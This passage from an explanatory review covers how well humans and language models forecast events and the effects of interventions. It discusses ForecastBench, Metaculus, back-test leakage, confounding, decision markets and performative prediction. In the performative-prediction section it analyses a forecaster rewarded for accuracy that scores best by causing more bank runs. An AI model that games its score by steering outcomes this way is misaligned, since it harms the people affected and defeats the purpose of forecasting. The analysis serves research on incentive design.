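Nuclear specialists beat the base rate by a wide margin at 10 and 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the nuclear events that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. The generalists' averages were 52% and 13%. On borders, specialist knowledge made no difference, but both groups beat the base rate. Their skill score on borders fell from roughly a third at 5 and 10 years to about a tenth at 25.

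This was surprising because, as Muehlhauser recounts, Tetlock had written in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and occasional lucky hits. Tetlock attributed this to the butterfly effect. But few of the ten-year forecasts he had collected were due for scoring when he first analysed the data in 2005.

The new evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The nuclear results depend on three events, the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the North Korean test of 2006. The statistical analysis treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate cases, and Pakistan's nuclear tests account for five of them. A sceptic can add that any newspaper reader in 1997 could rule out countries like Sweden, and that ruling out a few of them is enough to beat the base rate. Tetlock and colleagues answer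 that the specialists still outperformed the generalists when only harder cases such as Iran, Iraq and Libya were counted. They also concede that they chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. So the skill horizon can be longer than 25 years for some questions, but nobody knows how common such questions are.

Forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the time span grew. If the chance of a border change is 10% in every five-year period, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people who gave 10% or more for the first period gave later probabilities below what this formula implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, especially at 25 years.

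Accuracy records are least informative about rare catastrophes. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. With only one outcome to observe, no one can tell whether the specialists judged the risk better or the world was lucky.

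### Forecasters against simple rules

A more recent tournament also compared people with simple rules, and the people did worse. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, on threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, at most about three years after the forecasts, while another 134 were still open.

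Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules predicting either no change or a continuation of current trends. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

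This is compatible with the Good Judgment Project's results because the baselines are different. The project's superforecasters did better than chance when forecasting a year ahead. Many questions in the 2022 tournament were about slow trends or unlikely events, and simple rules also do much better than chance on those.

The forecasters' biggest errors were underestimating progress in AI and overestimating progress in climate technology. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Telling forecasters to expect more change in general, or less, would have corrected one of these errors and made the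 other worse.

The Forecasting Research Institute had also hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on the risks up to 2100. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

In economics, simple rules can estimate uncertainty fairly well decades ahead. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tested six statistical models that used no human judgement on about 150 years of data for growth, inflation, interest rates and other quantities in up to 18 countries. Each model gave a range meant to contain the average value over the next 10, 25 or 50 years 68% of the time.

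For quantities that tend to return to a long-run average, such as economic growth, a model that assumes this return did reasonably well. Half of its success rates across the different samples were between 61% and 80% at 10 years, and between 53% and 78% at 25 years. For interest rates, which can drift for decades, the best model assumed that the latest value would persist, with a margin of error that grew over time. No model was well calibrated at 50 years, but the evidence is slight because only two non-overlapping 50-year periods fit between 1919 and 2020.

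A range can contain the outcome 68% of the time simply because it is wide, but Lunsford and West found that the well-calibrated models also did relatively well on a score that penalises wide ranges.

### Why old predictions are hard to score

Scoring predictions published decades ago would avoid the wait for new long-range forecasts to resolve. Muehlhauser looked into this, and his organisation commissioned a study of such predictions, but he learned little from them. Many are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but did not define "reliable". Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The study found two sources for the true number, but they disagree substantially, and one covers only people aged 15 and over.

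Old predictions rarely came with probabilities, which makes it hard to judge how well calibrated the forecasters were. Someone whose predictions came true half the time had excellent calibration if they gave each one a 50% chance, but very poor calibration if they gave each one 90%. There is usually no record of what a simple rule or an ordinary educated person would have predicted at the time, so a high success rate may only mean the questions were easy. Many of the forecasters also had little reason to take care, because nobody had a definite plan to check the results.

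### Forecasters as bystanders

Most people in these studies were forecasting events they had no influence over, such as elections in other countries. They could also revise their forecasts as news arrived, whereas an agent has to forecast before it acts. Tournaments rarely ask participants about the effects of their own choices. Most come closest with conditional questions, which ask whether one event will follow if another happens, and the Good Judgment Project's chart leaves those out.

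Open Philanthropy's staff are an exception, because they make forecasts about grants while deciding whether to award them. In 2019, Muehlhauser wrote that they worked under worse conditions than forecasters in a tournament. They wrote their own questions quickly, stated most of them too imprecisely to score, and rarely had clear data for a base rate. Some of their forecasts were about events that had never happened before. He thought this might make them less accurate than the experts in Tetlock's early studies, though he also listed advantages, such as training in calibration.

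When a decision-maker cancels an action because they forecast harm, nobody can score that forecast. This leaves a gap in even a careful decision-maker's record that a bystander's doesn't have. The remaining forecasts are about actions that went ahead, mostly because the decision-maker expected them to turn out well.

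## How well language models forecast events, and how far ahead

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few weeks or months. There is much less evidence about their accuracy a year ahead, and none yet from live tests at three years.

Forecasting systems built on language models answer the same kinds of questions as people in forecasting tournaments, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates. In a typical system, a program searches for news about each question, prompts a language model for several forecasts and averages them.

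### How ForecastBench works

The ForecastBench benchmark compares language models with superforecasters. Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute releases a new set of questions about future events, so no model can have read the answers. Each set now has 500 questions, half "dataset questions" and half "market questions".

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to generate its dataset questions by filling in templates with figures from public databases on subjects such as armed conflict, share prices and inflation. One question from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in the 30 days before 27 December. Forecasters can give up to eight probabilities per question, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years ahead.

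Market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Forecasters answer each with a single probability, and they usually see the market's price from ten days before their answers are due.

The human scores come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 200 of the questions. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 at horizons of up to 180 days. The median forecast of 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

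New systems answer new questions, which may be easier or harder than those of 2024, so raw Brier scores are no longer comparable. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe an adjustment for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose the market gives one event a 60% chance and another a 95% chance, and both happen:

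| Market price | Forecast | Forecaster's Brier score | Market's Brier score | Adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 70% | 0.0900 | 0.1600 | −0.0700 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | +0.0075 |

The 90% forecast has the better raw score, but only the 70% forecast improved on the market.

Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how well various forecasters did on them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* confirms that the superforecasters and the latest models have no questions in common, so the comparison between them is indirect. If superforecasters beat an old model by 0.02 on questions from 2024, and a new system beats the same old model by 0.03 on questions from 2026, the method implies that the new system would beat the superforecasters by 0.01. This assumes that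 the old model is equally good in both years, but models lose accuracy as their training data age. ForecastBench therefore drops ageing models from the estimate, so the comparison has to go through a chain of several models instead of one.

### Likely parity in July 2026

In October 2025, the best language model still trailed the superforecasters, and Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend to predict parity in November 2026. Parity seems to have come a few months early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, the first identified system to do so. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above them in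 preliminary results.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, the figure is between 14% and 16%, and a slightly worse system might produce the same result. The Forecasting Research Institute also cautions that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that extrapolating from them grows less reliable over time. It adds that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the margins of error overlap so much that the results fit parity better than a lead for AI.

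The new systems also had a very short record. ForecastBench ranks a system 50 days after it submits its first forecasts, when only its 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts have come due. The Cassi entry dates from 10 May 2026, so none of its longer dataset forecasts had come due when the result appeared in mid-July. The superforecasters' scores include forecasts made up to a year ahead. The difficulty adjustment is meant to correct for this difference in horizons, but it can't if AI systems lose skill faster than people do as the horizon grows. The July result is therefore evidence of parity about a month ahead on dataset questions, and no more than about two months ahead on market questions.

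The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the old human scores. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed the July result in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint is that AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from 2024. It also says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone" and had little chance to update their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. The company is right about updating, but Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see each other's forecasts and discuss every question for roughly the second half of the nine days.

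An earlier article, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, objects that many of the questions concern weather, sport and finance, where a machine benefits from quick access to data. It adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range ones with plentiful data, while the longer-range ones that depend more on judgement are still pending. It also quotes a superforecaster's warning that, with so many AI entries, one would eventually pass the human score by luck.

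These objections limit the result to the kinds of question and the time horizons that ForecastBench has scored, but they don't show that superforecasters are still ahead. The shortage of long-range results is the most serious limit when judging how far ahead the systems can forecast.

Good Judgment also suspects that top systems mostly repeat market prices. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying is a good strategy because markets are accurate, but it doesn't show that a system can predict events itself.

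Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used ForecastBench's public data to compare entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. On the benchmark's index, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. ForecastBench's own test models scored about 51.5 when they weren't given the market price and 68.1 when they were, but they would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged.

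Cassi's system probably did more than copy the market price in its prompt. It and the superforecasters had the two best results against the market, and on average both beat the due-date price, even though that price was ten days newer than the one in the prompt. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations. On the 57 market questions that had resolved by August, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, a skill score of 0.17. Each forecaster's lead over the market is statistically significant when tested alone. Testing them alone is reasonable here because other people had singled out both forecasters before Dominus did the analysis.

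### A comparison with current human forecasters

The forecasting site Metaculus has regularly compared bots with its top forecasters, whom it calls Pros. Both answer the same new questions in the same season, so the comparison doesn't rely on an old human score or an adjustment for difficulty. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average score per question of a team of the best bots against a team of Pros. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

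| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 is far too small to distinguish from luck. Pros still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked ten of them and all the bots individually. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, much worse than the team of the ten best bots.

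This is stronger evidence of parity than the ForecastBench result, because the people were also forecasting in 2026. But Good Judgment points out that Metaculus's questions in these contests are all short-term, a weakness the ForecastBench result shares.

### Accuracy as the outcome approaches

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that measures how forecast accuracy changes as an event gets closer. Each language model receives the same news summaries and current market prices, then makes a forecast. It forecasts again whenever the time left has halved, until shortly before the event. For an event 16 days away, the model would forecast 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days ahead, and so on.

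Across 1,367 events, the Brier scores of both the models and the market generally improved as the outcome approached. Several leading models were more accurate than the market well in advance, but less accurate in the final hours. About 76% of the events were in sport, where trading can continue during a match and the price can change after every goal. The main results therefore exclude forecasts from the last three hours. On the remaining forecasts, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error.

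*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 markets from the exchange Kalshi. The models could search the web for pages from before the forecast date but did not see the market price. Each model made forecasts at five points in a market's life, from just after opening to just before closing. The table gives skill scores for three of the models with the market price as the baseline, so a positive score means the model beat the market.

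| Model | Just after opening | 25% | 50% | 75% | Just before closing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.084 | −0.250 | −0.373 | −0.510 | −0.734 |

At first sight, Claude seems to see the far future better than the near future. But the baseline improves much faster than the model. Lee and colleagues publish the skill scores at each point but not the Brier scores behind them, so the following ones are invented to match Claude's results:

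| | Market's Brier score | Claude's Brier score | Skill score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just after opening | 0.200 | 0.167 | +0.167 |
| Just before closing | 0.040 | 0.073 | −0.829 |

In this example, Claude's own error falls by more than half, but the market's falls by four-fifths.

Soon after a market opens, few people have traded and the price may not yet reflect public information, so a model that reads the news can improve on it. Near closing, traders react to events within minutes. Claude's results fit this explanation. Web search raised its skill score by 0.19 just after opening and by 1.38 just before closing, so late in a market Claude was limited most by a lack of recent news, which searching only partly fixed.

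The skill score also magnifies small errors when an outcome is nearly certain. If the market price implies a 97% chance, the model forecasts 90% and the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.0009 and the model's is 0.01. Both forecasts are good, but the model's skill score is about −10. Claude's skill score was +0.301 where the price was within ten percentage points of 50%, and −0.692 where it was above 90% or below 10%. The Prophet Arena researchers also found that models tend to avoid extreme probabilities, which lowers their skill scores most when the market price is close to 0% or 100% and proves right.

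The five points don't correspond to fixed horizons either. The markets lasted between 2 and 337 days, so "just after opening" can mean two days before the outcome or eleven months before it. Finding a skill horizon would require sorting the forecasts by the number of days remaining and comparing them with a baseline that doesn't improve as news arrives, such as the base rate. The study also reports no margins of error, and with 150 markets they could be wide.

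### Can AI outdo trained people at geopolitics?

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. The results so far are compatible with this. ForecastBench and Metaculus both found rough parity between AI and humans, though neither covers only geopolitics. In TimeSeek, all ten models were less accurate than the market on politics. Claude had a skill score of −0.379, while GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without web search but fell to −0.484 with it. However, these scores come from only 30 political markets and from models that are no longer the best.

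The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now considers them close. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but he also cites the public leaderboard of a Metaculus tournament, where AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026.

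Whether AI will far surpass the best human forecasters depends partly on how much of the remaining error is avoidable. If the best people already forecast elections and wars nearly as well as the available information allows, even a far more intelligent system could beat them only slightly, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be right. The bots' rapid progress is weak evidence either way, because their scores would have risen in the same way whether they are about to level off or to pass the human level. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI may yet exceed superforecasters on its benchmark.

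Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, before the end of the year. It solved one in that time. Alexander agrees that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, but reports that researchers still think it is worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, which are closer to predicting the effects of an action.

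### Leakage in tests on past events

Testing one-year forecasts live takes a year. Researchers can get results much sooner with a back-test, in which they ask a model to "forecast" past events using only information from before they happened. The risk is leakage, where the model has access to information from after the supposed forecast date.

Leakage can come from the training data, because a model that has read about an election result cannot reliably set that knowledge aside. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, cites an experiment in which researchers told models to pretend not to know the outcomes and found a 52% gap in Brier scores. Leakage can also come from web search, because a search engine may list an article under the wrong date, or a site may have updated a pre-election page to mention the winner.

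When two forecasters' scores are close, even a little leakage can change which one comes out ahead. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that searches the news and has a supervising model reconcile several forecasts. According to the Metaculus review, it scored 0.108 in a back-test on two old rounds of ForecastBench, slightly better than the 0.111 for superforecasters. About 1.65% of its search results contained leaked information. Leaks that gave away the answers to 3% of questions of average difficulty could explain the whole 0.003 lead. There is no evidence that this happened, but the back-test can't rule it out. Alur and colleagues also ran a live test on 64 markets, which they consider too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

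The review describes another back-test in which a model beat the Metaculus crowd on 177 questions, scoring 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). The model won only after a statistical correction to its probabilities, which the crowd's forecasts did not receive. An informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed.

TimeSeek is also a back-test, and it only partly protects against leakage. Lee and colleagues used only markets that resolved after October 2025, the latest training cutoff that any of the models' developers reports. This should keep the outcomes themselves out of the training data. But some of the markets had opened many months earlier. A model trained on data up to the summer of 2025 could draw on months of later news when making a forecast dated February 2025, while the market price from February reflected none of that news.

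Remembering later events would help models most just after a market opens, which is when some of them beat the market. GPT-5.2 had a skill score of +0.125 at that point without web search, as one would expect if it remembered later events. Claude scored about −0.02 without search, which fits this explanation less well. ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and the Metaculus contests avoid the problem because nobody knows the outcomes when the models answer.

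### The longest horizon measured so far

The longest fixed horizon at which anyone has scored language models in a live test is one year. ForecastBench's first one-year forecasts, made in July 2024, came due in July 2025. Its overall scores combine these with forecasts made a week or a month ahead, so a good overall score doesn't establish skill at one year. Market questions can take more than a year to resolve, and at least one that superforecasters answered in July 2024 resolved two years later, but a handful of such questions isn't enough to establish skill beyond one year.

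Nobody has yet found a language model's skill horizon for world events. Human superforecasters still had some skill about a year ahead, and a few specialists had skill 25 years ahead on slow-changing subjects.

The Metaculus review cites a back-test over a longer period, the Daily Oracle benchmark. Models' accuracy on its true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Giving the models news articles reduced the fall but didn't eliminate it. The fall measures how quickly a model's knowledge goes out of date, which is related to how far ahead it can forecast but not the same. Some of the fall may also be due to leakage, if the models had read about the earlier events in training.

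Back-tests can't provide long-range results for the newest models. In December 2026, a back-test of a model with training data up to October 2025 can cover at most about 14 months, because a longer test would have to start before the training data end. A three-year back-test needs a model whose training data ended at least three years ago.

ForecastBench's first three-year forecasts come due in July 2027, its five-year forecasts in 2029 and its ten-year forecasts in 2034. The first three-year scores will be for models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo.

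## Predicting the effect of an intervention

An AI system can match the best human forecasters on elections and interest rates and still misjudge the effects of its own actions. It can forecast an event from the circumstances that usually precede it, but to predict the effect of an action, it must estimate what would happen if it changed those circumstances itself. Past patterns can be a poor guide to this because people's reasons for acting when they did may also have affected the outcome.

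### Observing an action and taking it

Suppose a company has 1,000 idle servers. Of these, 800 are unused, and switching them off does no harm. The other 200 still run an occasional job, and switching one of them off always causes a fault. The company's engineers know the servers well and have switched off 400 of them, mostly unused ones.

| | Unused | Still needed | Share that cause a fault when off |
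| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers switched off | 392 | 8 | 2% |
| Engineers left on | 408 | 192 | 32% |
| All idle servers | 800 | 200 | 20% |

A forecaster that learns from the company's records will give every shutdown a 2% chance of causing a fault. This forecast is calibrated as long as the engineers choose which servers to shut down. If an agent instead switches off the remaining servers at random, the true chance of a fault is 32% per shutdown.

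Statisticians write the probability of a fault given an observed shutdown as P(fault | shutdown), which is 2% here. P(fault | do(shutdown)) is the probability of a fault if someone switches off a server regardless of the usual reasons, and it is 20% across all the idle servers. The two differ because the engineers' knowledge influenced which servers they switched off, and the records don't contain that knowledge. An unrecorded factor that affects both the action and the outcome is called an unobserved confounder.

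Shops face the same problem with prices. If a retailer offers bigger discounts when it expects strong demand, low prices will coincide with high sales partly because demand was high anyway. Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, calculate the resulting error for a simple case. Let β be the true percentage change in sales when the price p rises by 1%, ξ the unrecorded demand, and δ the strength with which the retailer cuts prices as demand rises. A model fitted to the sales records learns

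$$\beta - \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log p)}$$

instead of β. If a 1% price rise really cuts sales by 2% and the second term is 0.5, the model will predict a cut of 2.5%. More records don't help, because the second term stays the same however many there are.

Hong and colleagues simulated sales of 40 tissue products in 731 stores, which let them compute the true effect of a 10% price change. More data alone generally improved the models' sales forecasts, but it did not improve their predictions of the price change's effect. The researchers then added instruments, which are variables that influence the price but affect sales only through it. With these, LightGBM, a standard prediction program, reduced its sales forecast error from 0.335 to 0.306. But its error in predicting the effects of price changes rose from 0.092 to 0.153, which is worse than the 0.144 it would have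 scored by predicting no effect at all.

Double machine learning, an econometric method that uses instruments to isolate price changes unrelated to demand, forecast sales less accurately than either version (0.362), but its error on price effects was only 0.046.

### Actions no one has taken

Now suppose an analyst sees only that the engineers switched off 400 servers and caused 8 faults. The remaining servers also carry a risk of about 2% if the engineers chose at random, but they could be much riskier if the engineers chose safe servers. Both explanations fit the records equally well, so the analyst needs other information, such as a list of the jobs each server runs.

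Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *CAFE* that even when every variable is recorded, different causal structures can produce identical data yet imply different outcomes for the same individual under another treatment. Their method combines the predictions of the plausible structures. An analyst who did this for the servers, giving equal weight to risks of 32% and 2%, would forecast a risk of 17%. This fairly reflects the analyst's uncertainty, but it is 15 percentage points from the true risk under either explanation.

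The company can find out how the engineers chose the servers by switching off 100 of the remaining ones at random. It should see about 32 faults if the engineers had chosen safe servers, and about 2 if they had chosen at random. Random choice works because it doesn't depend on what the engineers knew. However, the test itself may cause 32 faults, and few companies would run a similar test that wiped disks at random.

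Markets designed to advise on decisions have a related problem. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) credits the economist Robin Hanson with the term "decision markets" for markets in which people forecast what will happen if a policy is adopted. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the usual design, which has one market for each possible action and a rule for choosing an action based on the forecasts. If the rule is always to take the action with the best forecast, traders may profit from dishonesty, because nobody can score forecasts about rejected actions.

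Suppose a company will choose whichever of two plans a prediction market rates more likely to succeed. The market gives plan A an 80% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, but a trader knows that A's true chance is 50% and B's is 60%. The market pays traders for reducing the Brier score of its forecast, but only for the plan the company chooses. If the trader honestly lowers A to 50%, the company picks B and the trader earns nothing. If the trader lowers A only to 61%, the company picks A, the worse plan, and the trader expects to earn 0.30² − 0.11², or about 0.078.

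The company can restore the incentive to be honest by choosing a plan at random, giving every plan some chance, and paying more for forecasts about plans it was unlikely to choose. If an honest forecast leaves plan A with a 10% chance of being chosen, the company multiplies the payment for A by ten. The trader then expects to earn 0.30², or 0.09, which is more than they would earn by lying.

But the company must now sometimes choose a plan it expects to be worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. The paper proposes scoring experts on observable stand-ins for the consequences, so that the decision-maker can always take the best-rated action.

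### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast is also an action, and it can change the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for this in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Suppose an agency publishes the probability θ that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank this year, and gives the same figure for many similar banks. The forecast frightens depositors, so the true probability of a run becomes

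$$q(\theta) = 0.1 + 0.8\,\theta$$

A prediction is performatively stable if it is the best prediction for the outcomes it brings about. Here that requires θ = 0.1 + 0.8θ, so θ is 50%. The agency will reach this figure if it keeps updating its forecast to the latest result. If it publishes 20%, it will see runs at 26% of banks. If it then publishes 26%, it will see runs at about 31%, and so on up to 50%, where its forecasts match the results.

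The expected Brier score is (θ − q)² + q(1 − q), as before, but q now depends on the forecast:

| Published forecast | Banks with a run | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The stable forecast in the table is perfectly calibrated, yet it gets the worst possible score. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen more generally, and that the gap between a stable prediction and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

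The forecaster can now reduce even the q(1 − q) part of the score by making the outcome more predictable. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy does equally well by publishing 0%, which leaves 10% of banks with a run, or 100%, which raises that to 90%. If the formula were 0.12 + 0.8θ, publishing 100% would score 0.08 and publishing 0% would score 0.12, so the forecaster would do best by causing as many runs as possible. A later review, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares the search for the best score to a game in which the forecaster moves first and the population responds.

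Developers can aim for a stable prediction instead. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that stability is easier to verify and that the main methods for reaching it only require retraining. In the bank example, retraining on past results doesn't reward the forecaster for causing runs, but it still leads to a forecast that causes runs at half the banks, five times as many as if the forecaster published 0%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that even meeting a much stricter standard of calibration guarantees only that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be the worst one.

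### Predicting the results of social experiments

Researchers can use randomised experiments to test directly whether a model can predict the effect of an intervention. They describe an experiment to the model and compare its prediction with the measured difference between the groups.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments in the United States. The model simulated how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of a survey, and the researchers calculated the effects from the differences between versions. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as good as that of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished and so could not have been in the training data.

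In 2026, *Nature* published a revised version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. It expands a second test, on "megastudies", from 9 studies with 346 effects to 15 with 606. Correlations between predicted and actual effects were lower in this test, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The paper also reports that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an economist who reviewed the study.

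Overestimating every effect by the same factor doesn't lower a model's correlation with the true effects. A model that doubled every effect would have a correlation of 1, but its squared error would be the same as if it had always predicted no effect. A campaign could still use it to choose the better of two messages. To decide whether either message is worth its cost, the campaign would have to halve the predictions, and it would only know to do that if earlier experiments had shown they were twice the true size.

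*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found that people overestimate effects too, based on forecasts for 66 research projects with known results. The average forecast was still quite informative, but more confident forecasters were less accurate, and expertise in the field did not help.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. Vivalt gave models the published plans of studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The models had no web access, and the results came out after their training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 100.

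GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021. Always predicting no effect would have given an error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect in the other papers would have given 0.035. Its skill score is therefore 0.47 against the no-effect baseline and 0.39 against the average-effect baseline. Five of the six models tested were well calibrated, with about 80% of results falling inside their 80% ranges.

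The trials in this sample may be unusually easy to predict, because Vivalt needed studies with detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer. An agent deciding whether to switch off a server seldom has such a plan. The study also has no human forecasts on the same questions, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra forecasts trial results better than people do.

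A model that imitates people convincingly may still be poor at predicting what will change their behaviour. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) simulated 59,508 participants in a 62-country climate experiment. Three small, older models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard regressions fitted to real data, but their errors on the effects of the interventions were twice as large. Showing the models examples of similar people's answers made the simulated answers more realistic but mostly made the predicted effects less accurate. Claude 3 Haiku's error on the effects on people's actions rose from 8 to 44 percentage points.

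The models also linked belief and action too closely. Among the real participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11, compared with 0.39 in one model's simulated answers.

There is less evidence on policy changes. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict the effects of five rule changes to a fact-checking service on Weibo, a Chinese social network, on activity there. The models had some success predicting whether activity would rise or fall, but simulations based on them reproduced daily activity poorly. Weibo did not randomise the changes, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without them, and other events may have caused some of the differences from that estimate.

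### Predicting the results of AI research

AI agents that do research need to know which ideas are worth testing. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks. Five models then predicted how each change would affect the program's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variance in the results. The figures for the weakest, Kimi K3, were 69% and 13%. The study did not compare the models with humans.

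Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Claude had predicted only about 1.2 on average. But any forecaster with incomplete information will show this pattern, because the most extreme results are partly due to things it couldn't have known. Someone choosing an experiment instead needs to know how much an idea improves the score when the model predicts a given gain. The study's figures imply that for each additional standard deviation of gain Claude predicted, the actual gain rose by only about 0.8. For this purpose, its predictions were too large, like those in the social experiments.

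Results of past experiments can greatly improve predictions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 records of AI experiments and asked Claude Opus 5 to rank untested changes by how much they would help. Across five research settings, giving the model records from the same setting raised the average correlation between its ranking and the true one from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, the correlation was 0.61 at low reasoning effort without records. Adding records raised it to 0.89, while using maximum effort without them raised it only to 0.65.

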